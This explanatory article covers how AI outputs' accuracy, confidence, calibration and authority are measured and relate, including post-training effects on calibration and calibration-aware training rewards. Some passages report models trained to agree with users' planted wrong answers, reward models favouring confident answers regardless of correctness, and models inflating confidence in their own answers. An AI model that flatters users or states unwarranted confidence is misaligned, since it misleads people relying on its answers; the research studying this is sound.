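# Accuracy, confidence, calibration and authority in AI outputs

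## What accuracy, confidence, calibration and authority each measure

Accuracy is the share of an artificial-intelligence (AI) system's outputs that are correct. Confidence is how sure the system is, or sounds, about a particular output. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the system is right. Authority is the weight that people and procedures give to an output. An output may be a chatbot's answer, the summary at the top of a search results page, or a risk score that triggers an alert on a hospital ward. Much of the vocabulary is older than these systems. Weather forecasters have worked on how to score stated probabilities since at least 1950, and the theory of authority comes from political philosophy and the philosophy of knowledge.

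In everyday speech, people call all four "reliability" or "trust". The division here follows Nakrani's *Accuracy, Confidence, Calibration, and Authority*, a chapter of a consultant's book on AI products. Calibration is a relation between confidence and accuracy, so it cannot vary freely once those two are fixed. Nakrani therefore overstates the separation in calling the four independent.

### Accuracy, and two kinds of confidence

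An accuracy figure needs a stated set of cases. A system that answers 80 of 100 test questions correctly has an accuracy of 80% on those questions, but it may do better or worse on the questions customers type. Somebody also has to decide what counts as correct, which is easy for multiple-choice questions or for code that either passes its tests or fails them. It is harder for free text, where many answers may be acceptable and the marker has to mark each one "right" or "wrong". The figure also describes the set as a whole, so it doesn't show which 20 answers are wrong.

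Confidence applies to a single answer, and internal confidence is a number that the system computes for it. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, builds text out of tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a probability for each token given the ones before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, which tends to be lower for longer answers. Ten tokens at 0.9 each, for example, give 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Researchers often correct for length by taking the T-th root of the product, where T is the number of tokens, which brings the ten-token answer back to 0.9. The same answer can therefore have a confidence of 35% or 90%, depending on which measure the researcher chooses. Both measures also depend on the exact wording. "Paris" and "It is Paris" mean the same but have separate probabilities, which is one reason some researchers have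 the model answer a question several times, group the answers by meaning and count how many agree.

Expressed confidence is the degree of certainty conveyed by an output's wording or tone. It may be a number ("I am 80% sure"), a word such as "probably", or just an assured or hesitant tone. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, separate token probabilities from "verbalized" confidence, which the model states when prompted, and from behavioural signals such as hedging or refusing to answer. They stress that these are not interchangeable. A model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated statements, or the reverse. Most readers, and most programs that act on a chatbot's output, see only the text, so they respond to expressed confidence. Internal probabilities matter to developers, and to products that use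 them to decide whether to answer.

### Measuring calibration and discrimination

A system is calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives confidence p, a fraction p are right. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so a single answer can't be calibrated or miscalibrated.

The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the idea into one number. An analyst sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

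ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accₖ − confₖ|

N is the number of answers, nₖ is the number in bin k, and accₖ and confₖ are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. Zero is the best value.

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends heavily on the choice of bins. For example, a system might give 90% confidence on 50 questions and get 35 right (70%), then give 70% confidence on another 50 and get 45 right (90%). With a bin for each group, the ECE is 0.2. With one bin for all 100 questions, average confidence and accuracy are both 80%, so the ECE is zero, even though the system is less accurate when it is more confident. Chance also affects the ECE. A perfectly calibrated system with a true success rate of 80% will typically miss 80 correct answers out of 100 by about three in either direction, so an ECE of 0.03 on a test that small may be due to chance alone.

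The Brier score, which Brier proposed in 1950 for judging forecasters, needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1 / N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. An answer given at 95% confidence adds 0.0025 to the sum of squared errors if it is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong. If an answer has a true chance q of being right and the system reports p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero when p equals q, so a system gets the best expected score by reporting the true chance. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. ECE is not one, because a system can push its ECE towards zero by reporting its overall accuracy every time, as Sanz-Guerrero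 and von der Wense point out.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever the numbers themselves are. The usual measure is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is easier to grasp as a probability. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random:

AUROC = P(the right one has the higher confidence) + ½ × P(the two are tied)

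An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. Only the order counts, so adding the same amount to every confidence leaves the AUROC unchanged. Terms vary between fields. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) calls this property ranking and reserves "discrimination" for measures such as precision and recall, which are calculated after applying a threshold. It also warns against reading the Brier score as a measure of calibration alone, since the score reflects both calibration and the informativeness of the forecasts.

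### Three systems that are each right 80 times in 100

Suppose three systems, A, B and C, each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. A gives a confidence of 80% on every question, and B gives 95% on every question. C gives 95% on 60 questions and gets 57 of them right, then gives 57.5% on the other 40 and gets 23 right.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
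| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.1825 | 0.126 |
| Reliability term | 0 | 0.0225 | 0 |
| Resolution term | 0 | 0 | 0.034 |
| Uncertainty term | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.78 |

All three systems have the same accuracy. ECE distinguishes B, which is overconfident by 15 points, from A and C, which are both perfectly calibrated. It does not distinguish A from C, although C has the better Brier score.

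A decomposition that Murphy published in 1973 explains why. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives it as

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

and the three terms as

reliability = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × (accₖ − pₖ)²

resolution = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × (accₖ − acc)²

uncertainty = acc × (1 − acc)

where pₖ is one of the confidence values the system uses, accₖ the accuracy on the answers that get that value, and acc the accuracy overall. Reliability in this sense is a penalty, despite the name: it is zero for a calibrated system and grows with miscalibration. Resolution is a credit for sorting the questions into groups with different success rates. Uncertainty depends on the accuracy alone and is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for all three systems. The sum is exact when a system uses a few distinct values, as these do. If an analyst has to bin a continuous spread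 of values first, a small remainder can appear.

B's reliability term is (0.80 − 0.95)² = 0.0225, which is the whole difference between B's score and A's. C's resolution term is 0.6 × (0.95 − 0.80)² + 0.4 × (0.575 − 0.80)² = 0.03375, and subtracting this from 0.16 gives C's score of 0.126. A's resolution term is zero because A puts every question in one group.

Siegert also shows that reliability and resolution are each a difference between two Brier scores. Reliability is how much a system's score would improve through recalibration, which replaces each stated confidence with the success rate observed at that confidence. Recalibrating B changes each 95% to 80%, which turns it into A, so A is the best result that adjusting B's numbers can achieve. Resolution is how much better the recalibrated system scores than a constant forecast of the average success rate. That constant forecast is also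 A, so A is the baseline for measuring C's resolution.

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) observes that reliable, or calibrated, forecasts are not difficult to produce when there is no constraint on how much information they carry. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. Zhu and Ebert, writing on the verification of weather forecasts, add that a statistical correction can in principle always repair reliability but can never supply resolution.

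That asymmetry can reverse a ranking of systems. If C's figures are inflated from 95% to 99% and from 57.5% to 90%, its ECE rises to 0.154 and its Brier score to 0.169, both worse than A's. But its AUROC stays at 0.78. A developer could use a record of past answers to correct the two figures and restore C's original performance, but no relabelling of A's figures would make it match C.

Even specialists confuse calibration with discrimination. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue for calibration by comparing two models that are each right 90% of the time, one of which flags its errors. But flagging errors takes discrimination. By their own definition, a model that always gives 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though it flags no errors. They also rate AUROC as less useful in deployment than calibration, but comparing A and C suggests otherwise for a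 user who has to choose which answers to check.

### Authority: given, built in and deserved

"Authority" can mean the weight readers give an output because of how and where it appears, such as under a company's logo, in a clean layout, in a firm tone or above the other search results. It can also mean the power a procedure gives an output to trigger an action. When hospital software pages a nurse because a score has passed a threshold, the score has authority whether or not anyone believes it. Warranted authority is the weight an output deserves, given how reliable it is compared with what the user would otherwise rely on.

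The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004, substantively revised 2025) draws a similar line between de facto authority, which people generally obey because many of them think it is entitled to obedience, and normative authority, which is entitled to it. The entry also separates theoretical authorities, such as a doctor whose diagnosis is a reason to believe something, from practical ones, whose directives are reasons to act. A chatbot's answer may have theoretical authority. An alert that staff must respond to under hospital rules is closer to a directive.

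The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential account of when authority is justified. In *The Problem of Authority*, he describes the problem as how to justify subjecting one's will to another's. He concedes that many found his solution, the "service conception", implausible and that it may look too thin. Its core is the normal justification thesis, which concerns reasons that already apply to a person, whatever anyone tells her. The normal way to justify an authority over her is to show that she will probably comply better with those reasons by accepting its directives than by trying to follow the reasons directly. On Raz's view, such a directive also pre-empts some of her own reasons, meaning that it replaces them rather than being weighed alongside them. It can replace a narrow set of reasons, as when a manager's instruction overrides an employee's opinion about what is efficient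 but not her objection that the task is dangerous.

Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, extends Raz's account from action to belief. In one of her two versions of the thesis, another person's belief is authoritative for me if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to form a true belief and avoid a false one by believing what the authority believes than by working the matter out myself. In the other, I judge instead that the resulting belief is more likely to survive my own later reflection. In both, the authority's belief replaces my other reasons. Baril, in *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's 2012 book of the same name, notes that even thermometers and GPS devices count as authorities in this sense. Believing something because a speaker tells us so also requires trust in the speaker's sincerity, in addition to her accuracy.

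Suppose a reader with a good library finds the truth on 90% of the questions she looks up. If she accepts all 100 of C's answers, 80 will be right. If she accepts the 60 confident answers and looks up the 40 doubtful ones, she gets 57 right from the first group and 36 from the second, for a total of 93. Looking up all 100 would give her only 90, because C is right more often than she is on the confident 60. By the truth version of the test, C therefore has warranted authority over her on those 60 questions but not on the other 40, and she can use its confidence figures to tell which are which.

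Suppose she takes A's and B's stated confidence at face value and compares it with her own 90% accuracy. A states 80%, so she goes to the library every time and gets 90 answers right. B states 95%, so she accepts all its answers and gets 80 right. The systems are equally accurate, but she gets ten fewer answers right with B because it is overconfident and she defers to it.

Much of this result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the reader has a library. Without one, a reader whose guesses are right half the time should believe all three systems on every question, since even C's doubtful answers are right more often than that. Siegert similarly advises forecasters to compare a forecast with what people would use without it, because a weak benchmark makes the forecast look better than it is. The second assumption is that looking things up works as well on the doubtful questions as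 on the rest. Some doubt comes from gaps in what the model has learned, which a library can fill, but some comes from ambiguous questions. If the reader's searches succeeded on only 60% of the 40 doubtful questions, she would end with 81 right instead of 93, which is hardly worth the trouble. Deciding how much checking is worthwhile means choosing a threshold.

She also has to know which system she is dealing with. In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani criticises a further condition in Raz's account, under which people are justified in following an authority only if they can form reliable beliefs that it is legitimate. Whatever its merits for governments, the condition matters for AI outputs, because a "95%" on the screen looks the same whether it comes from B or from C. She can tell them apart only by checking a record of past answers.

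### Whether an AI output should replace one's own reasons

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, holds that some systems already qualify as "artificial epistemic authorities" because they are in a better position than the user to get at the truth in their domain. The argument for full pre-emption, which means replacing your own reasons with the system's verdict, is based on track record. If a system reliably outperforms you, mixing your own evidence into its verdict risks making you less accurate.

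Lange nevertheless rejects full pre-emption because the standard objections to it are stronger when the authority is a machine. Any authority may miss something the user knows, but a system's impressive record can lead users to assume that it has already taken their reasons into account. An opaque system may give a verdict without reasons, so a doctor who gives up her own reasoning gets none in return. AI systems also do not show the hesitation or self-doubt that reveals when a human expert is beyond her competence. This last objection applies fully to A and B but less to C, where a drop from 95% to 57.5% serves the same purpose as hesitation.

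Lange's alternative is a "total evidence" view, in which the user weighs the output alongside her other reasons. She defers to the system unless the question lies outside the domain in which it has proved itself, there is evidence of bias or recurring error, a comparably reliable human or system disagrees, or she has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. In any of those cases, she withholds or revisits deference. Both views therefore recommend the same belief in ordinary cases, but they disagree about how to treat contrary evidence.

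For yes-or-no questions, a reader can calculate how much contrary evidence it takes to outweigh one of C's confident answers. Suppose the answer has a 95% chance of being right, and library searches are right 90% of the time and err independently. If one search contradicts C, the chance that C is right falls to 68% (0.95 × 0.10 weighed against 0.05 × 0.90), so C is still more likely to be right than wrong. If two searches contradict it, the chance falls to 19%, but a reader who has let C's answer replace her other reasons will go on believing it. The track-record argument therefore works against one weaker source but not against two that agree. A defender of pre-emption can reply that two agreeing searches are a better authority than C, but finding that out requires weighing the evidence.

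*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) rejects the idea that high predictive accuracy gives AI systems expertise and authority over humans, and denies that they can have genuine epistemic expertise. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, answer a related critique by separating expertise from authority. On their reading, the comparison between AI and human experts is meant to show that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust without being an expert. Warranted authority in the comparative sense requires only this weaker claim.

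### Measuring reliance

Nobody can observe directly how much weight a reader gives an output. Researchers observe reliance, the behaviour of following it. In a common design a participant, the "judge", makes a numerical estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final one. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance to the advice that the participant covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

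If someone first guesses that two cities are 100 km apart, sees an estimate of 200 km and settles on 140 km, their weight of advice is 0.4. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it outright gives 1. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first guess.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found that people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. These descriptions were the only unique predictor of the overall weight people gave to advice. AI advice got similar weights in a forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), where the average was 0.38 for an "enterprise" AI shown alone. When participants also saw a "personal" AI's recommendation, the fitted weights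 were 0.37 on the enterprise AI, 0.28 on the personal one and 0.35 on their own first forecast.

Whether a weight of 0.38 is too high or too low depends on how accurate the adviser is relative to the judge. If their errors are unbiased and independent, the best weight is 0.5 when the two are equally accurate and 0.8 when the adviser's typical error is half the judge's. Weight of advice measures how much authority the judge gives the adviser, but determining how much the adviser deserves requires comparing their errors.

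When answers are either right or wrong, researchers can't measure how far users move toward the advice, so they count how often users follow it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which reviews these measures, describes the agreement fraction (how often users agree with the advice) and the switch fraction (how often they change their first answer after seeing it), and notes that neither captures whether the reliance was appropriate. A reader who accepts everything from A, B or C has an agreement fraction of 100% and accepts 20 errors from each. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines appropriate reliance as following the advice when it helps and disregarding it when it does not. Measuring it therefore requires separate counts for good and bad advice.

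### Why people merge the four

These measures partly overlap. The expected calibration error (ECE) cannot be smaller than the gap between a system's accuracy and its average confidence, so a system that is right 80% of the time and averages 95% confidence has an ECE of at least 0.15, however its confidence varies between answers. Warranted authority depends on accuracy, and also on discrimination when the user can check some answers but not others. Only the authority that readers and procedures actually give can take any value regardless of the other measures.

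Most of the confusion has more ordinary causes. Developers label a number between 0 and 1 a "confidence score", and Prati and Johari remark that people often interpret such scores as probabilities. A user who sees a score of 0.9 will expect nine right answers in ten, whether or not anyone has checked that the score is that reliable. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that readers interpret a model's statements as they would human conversation. People who speak firmly often have grounds for it, so readers may assume the same of a model. The score tables that developers publish with new models also contribute. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figures. They offer this as an illustration and allow that they may have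 missed isolated cases. Calibration figures would not be hard to produce, since most of the benchmarks in use already supply a confidence for each answer and a mark for whether it was right.

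## GPT-4 and later models: how post-training affects calibration

Post-training turns a base model, which only predicts text, into an assistant. The best-known evidence that it can damage calibration is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which plots GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training. Both plots use the same subset of MMLU, an English multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. For each question, OpenAI used the probabilities the model gave to all four answer options, not only the one it chose. The expected calibration error (ECE) of these probabilities rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it.

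Post-training did not make GPT-4 worse in general. The model did equally well on average before and after post-training on the multiple-choice exam questions OpenAI tried, and its score improved greatly on TruthfulQA, a test with tempting wrong options.

GPT-4's ECE of 0.074 is small partly because OpenAI counted all four options for each question. Three quarters of the entries are therefore wrong answers, most of which get low probabilities. Suppose system B from the previous section, which gives 95% to its chosen answer and is right 80% of the time, splits the other 5% evenly among the remaining three options. Its ECE on chosen answers is 0.15. If we count all the options, the chosen answers contribute 0.25 × 0.15. The others contribute 0.75 × 0.05, because each gets a probability of 1.7% but is correct 6.7% of the time. The total is 0.075, about the same as GPT-4's. GPT-4's ECE is therefore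 compatible with overconfidence of about 15 points in the answers users see. OpenAI does not give the ECE for chosen answers alone, so the true figure could be different.

Calibration also varies with the questions. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) measured it using the probability each model gave its chosen answer on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. For GPT-3.5, an older model, answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

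### Why predicting text rewards calibrated probabilities

A base model learns by predicting the next token in existing text. Its penalty, the log loss, is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose a model gives 70% to its main answer on some group of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. If we treat each question as a choice between two answers, the average loss is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or 0.696. Lowering the 70% to 60% reduces the loss to 0.673. No other figure gives a lower loss, because the log loss, like the Brier score, is a proper scoring rule. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that training should not miss such "easy wins".

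The argument is straightforward when the answer is one token, such as the letter B. It is harder to apply to free text, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" give the same answer but begin with different tokens. To lower its confidence in Paris, the model has to reduce the probability of every wording of that answer, starting with the first token. It therefore needs some internal estimate of what it will answer before it writes anything. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predict that a base model will be calibrated about the meaning of its answers when it can predict, from the question alone, which answers it is likely to give. This doesn't require it to identify the correct answer.

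They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated about meaning exactly when no adjustment of the "lower 70% to 60%" kind would reduce its loss. They assume that training finds all the easy adjustments, and support this assumption with partial proofs and experiments.

The experiments cover more than 650 combinations of model, question set and answer style, with models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each question, the researchers sampled 50 responses and grouped them by meaning. They used the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence and checked whether that group's answer was right. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including models with a billion parameters or fewer. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

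Base models became poorly calibrated when they reasoned step by step through maths problems. The theory predicts this, because a model usually can't work out what its answer will be before doing the working. The models were underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it was often only a weak plurality of the 50 samples.

However, the log loss does not guarantee calibration. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) found that the deep image classifiers of the time were typically overconfident, even though they were trained with this loss. A common explanation is that an image classifier may train on the same pictures many times, until it classifies nearly all of them correctly. After that, higher confidence still reduces the loss on those pictures but doesn't make the classifier more accurate on new ones. Language models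 train on most of their text only once or a few times. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer et al., 2021) later found that some newer image classifiers, especially non-convolutional ones, were well calibrated, so overconfidence is not a general property of deep networks.

### Why rewarding good answers does not

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, each gets a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. For maths and code, the reward can come from an automatic check instead. Neither reward usually depends on whether the model's probabilities are accurate.

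Suppose that on some kind of question answer X is right 60% of the time and answer Y 40% of the time, and that a calibrated model gives them exactly those probabilities. If training changes the probability of answering X to s, the expected reward is

0.6s + 0.4(1 − s) = 0.4 + 0.2s

which is highest when s = 1. The model therefore learns to answer X every time. Its accuracy on these questions rises from 52% to 60%, but its internal confidence in X rises from 60% to 100%. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, prove a more general result: if nothing in the reward encourages the model to keep its probabilities spread out, the best policy for a question puts all the probability on a single correct response. The trouble comes when the model carries that certainty over to new questions that it gets wrong.

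Human preferences can add to the problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites earlier work in which the reward models often favoured confident answers whether or not they were correct. Tests that give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer also encourage guessing.

Supervised fine-tuning is a form of post-training that does not use reward. The model still learns to predict text, in this case example instructions and responses. The loss is still the log loss, so under the theory there is no reason to expect worse calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model: the base model, one after supervised fine-tuning, and one that had also gone through direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Only the last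 was badly miscalibrated. This is better evidence about the cause of miscalibration than GPT-4's two plots, which do not separate the stages of post-training.

The training method may also explain an apparent counterexample. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested models that answer questions about images, before and after fine-tuning, and found that calibration improved on more datasets than it worsened on. The models came from the LLaVA and Qwen-VL families, whose developers relied on supervised fine-tuning for this stage.

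### What happened in newer open models

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues repeated the GPT-4 comparison on six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Post-training raised average accuracy on MMLU from 68.1% to 71.8% and average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.062 to 0.193. Adding the chat template, which labels the user's and the assistant's text, raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and ECE to 0.220. Most of the increase in ECE therefore occurred without the template.

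These ECE values aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe theirs as covering all four options, but the highest, 0.421 for the smaller Gemma model, appears to have been calculated from the chosen answers only. That model was right 58% of the time, so even if it had been completely certain of every answer it chose, its ECE across all options would be only about 0.21.

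Ma and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on maths problems with checkable answers, rewarding only correctness. Average accuracy on five maths tests rose from 49.0% to 60.4%. On one of them, the 2024 AIME (a US mathematics competition), the model's average internal confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The researchers also report that "positive calibration error", which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

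Ordinary ECE, however, fell from 0.311 to 0.248, because accuracy rose towards a confidence that was already too high. (By the paper's formula, the positive error could not exceed the ECE, so the researchers presumably averaged over only the overconfident bins.) Whether the model became "more overconfident" therefore depends on the measure used. The loss of discrimination is clearer, since the AUROC of the model's internal confidence fell from 0.796 to 0.749 and that of its stated confidence fell from 0.609 to 0.532, barely better than chance. Corrections applied afterwards, such as temperature scaling, can repair calibration but not discrimination.

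The one direct test covered here found no clear effect on calibration from training a model to agree with its user. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with wrong answers planted in the prompt, with a bonus for confident language. ECE on 1,000 MMLU questions went from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.38), so the result does not show the collapse named in the title. The training was short, and the model resisted it. Before training, it had corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts. Sahoo attributes the resistance to earlier instruction tuning, which suggests that the starting model had already been through the stage that does most of the damage to calibration.

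### Asking a model how sure it is

A developer who doesn't trust a model's token probabilities can ask the model to state its confidence. Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that for models trained with human feedback, the stated confidence was often better calibrated than the token probabilities.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues got the opposite result on their newer models. They showed each model a question with one of its four options as the answer. They then measured the model's confidence by the probability of the token "true" when asked whether the answer was correct, by a percentage it stated, and by a phrase it chose from a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". For the post-trained models in chat format, the average ECE was 0.29 with the token probability, 0.61 with percentages and 0.50 with phrases. The two papers used different models and questions,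 and most of the answers shown in the newer one were ones the model would not have given. Their results still show that a developer can't assume either token probabilities or stated confidence will be better calibrated without testing the model in question.

The same experiment uncovered a bias towards a model's own answers. The researchers placed an identical answer either in the assistant's part of the conversation or in the user's part, then asked for a confidence. On average, the models gave higher confidence to the answer presented as their own:

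| How the researchers measured confidence | Extra confidence when the answer is the model's "own" | Extra ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 points | 0.098 |
| Percentage | 18.1 points | 0.179 |
| Phrase | 26.8 points | 0.261 |

The size of the bias varied a lot. With percentages, it was 1.5 points for the larger Llama model and 35.4 for the larger Qwen model.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose presenting the model's answer back to it as if the user had written it, then asking for a confidence, which requires no retraining. Their test probably overstates the benefit. It used all four options for each question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong, and any method that lowers confidence across the board would appear to improve calibration. An assistant that is right 80% of the time has less overconfidence to reduce.

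### Putting calibration into the reward

Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward itself. The model gives an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1, and the reward is

reward = y − (c − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term rewards correctness, and the second subtracts the Brier score. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a wrong one earns −0.81. At 50% confidence, the rewards are 0.75 and −0.25.

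If the answer has a true chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = p² − (p − c)²

For any given answer, the model does best by setting c equal to p, which makes the last term zero. The remaining term, p², grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With p = 0.6, stating 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average and stating 100% earns 0.20. A reward for correctness alone would average 0.6 in both cases.

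*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows why the balance between the two terms matters. With the Brier penalty alone, the best expected reward is −p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the answer is right. This is zero whether the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong, so a model can get a perfect score by answering "Unknown" with zero confidence. When a small Qwen model was trained on this penalty alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets.

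Doubling the Brier penalty relative to the correctness term gives a best expected reward of p(2p − 1), where p is the probability that the answer is correct. This is negative whenever p is below one half, so a model gets more reward by giving up on hard questions. On a set of reading questions with some source documents removed, accuracy under this reward was 53% on the easy questions and 10% on the hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% under a correctness-only reward. On a set of maths problems, the same reward barely reduced accuracy. With equal weights, as in Damani and colleagues' reward, accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of correctness-only training throughout.

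Ma and colleagues found a higher cost on some difficult tests. They trained Qwen3-8B with several rewards and measured the confidence it stated:

| Training | Accuracy, five maths tests | ECE, five maths tests | Accuracy, AIME 2024 | AUROC, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 46.4% | 0.435 | 25.8% | 0.674 |
| Correctness reward | 57.4% | 0.372 | 40.0% | 0.556 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 56.5% | 0.139 | 32.8% | 0.823 |
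| Separate rewards for answer and confidence | 60.8% | 0.128 | 41.6% | 0.914 |

The Brier-type reward lowered accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on AIME 2024 but by only 0.9 on average across the five tests. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so 7.2 points is about two problems. Accuracy fell similarly on a coding test, from 32.0% to 26.7%. But average ECE fell by more than half, and on AIME 2024 the stated confidence went from barely useful to a good guide to which answers were right.

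Ma and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to a conflict within training. In an overconfident model, changes that make correct answers more likely also tend to raise confidence, while the calibration term pushes confidence down. When both act on the same tokens, they partly cancel. The method in the last row of the table separates them by having the model write its reasoning and answer first, then a confidence figure. Training rewards the reasoning and answer only for correctness, and the confidence figure only for accuracy as an estimate. The target for that figure combines whether this answer was right with how many of the model's eight attempts at the same question were right. The researchers report no loss of average accuracy, but so far only for one 8-billion-parameter model on maths and code.

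Another option is to reward the model for declining to answer. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) give 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and something in between for abstaining. With standard training, this reward could lead a model to abstain on everything, so they changed the training objective. At the most cautious setting, the share of AIME problems their 4-billion-parameter model answered wrongly fell from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the share it solved fell by 3.1 points. It declined most of the problems, and roughly two in three of the answers it did give were right, compared with about one in five at the least cautious setting. This method suits a product that can pass hard cases to a person, but it does not give a probability for each answer.

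### What a buyer cannot learn from developers' reports

All these 2026 experiments used open models, most of them small. Buyers of the leading commercial models depend largely on what the developers publish. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in nine recent model reports. They call the GPT-4 report a notable exception, whose example later releases did not follow. They want every benchmark result to come with a calibration score, and they want reviewers to treat a missing score as a flaw in method.

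Without such figures, a buyer cannot know whether answers a model gives with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten, or whether its confidence is higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. The open models give little basis for a guess, since their ECE on MMLU after post-training and in chat format ranged from 0.109 to 0.421. Accuracy is not a reliable guide to calibration either. The smaller Qwen model was more accurate than the smaller Llama model (73% against 69%) but worse calibrated (ECE of 0.24 against 0.17). Buyers can collect these figures themselves by recording the model's confidence on a few hundred of their own questions and marking the answers. They would need to repeat this whenever the supplier updates the model, because further post-training can change calibration even if accuracy stays the same.

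## The AA-Omniscience test: knowing more and guessing less

Developers seldom publish calibration figures, but Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, measures something related. Its AA-Omniscience test asks models factual questions and lets them decline to answer. Of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, the company calculates the share it answers wrongly instead of declining. The company calls this share the hallucination rate, because a plausible falsehood produced by a language model is usually called a hallucination.

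### Questions, grades and scores

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as business, law, health and software engineering. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed ambiguous ones. The researchers also tried the questions on models from many developers to make sure they were hard enough. Models answer without search or other tools. In the prompt, the researchers instruct them to say so if they do not know, because that is better than a wrong answer.

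Every question has a short, exact answer, and a second model grades the replies. One question asks for the higher heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. "I'm not certain of the exact value" counts as not attempted. A reply that admits ignorance and then offers two names, one of them right, also counts as not attempted. The test therefore distinguishes only two levels of expressed confidence, answering and declining.

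If c answers are correct, p partially correct and i incorrect, and the model declines a questions, the total is N = c + p + i + a and the scores are

accuracy = c / N

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / N

The net score, called the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. It is zero when a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones.

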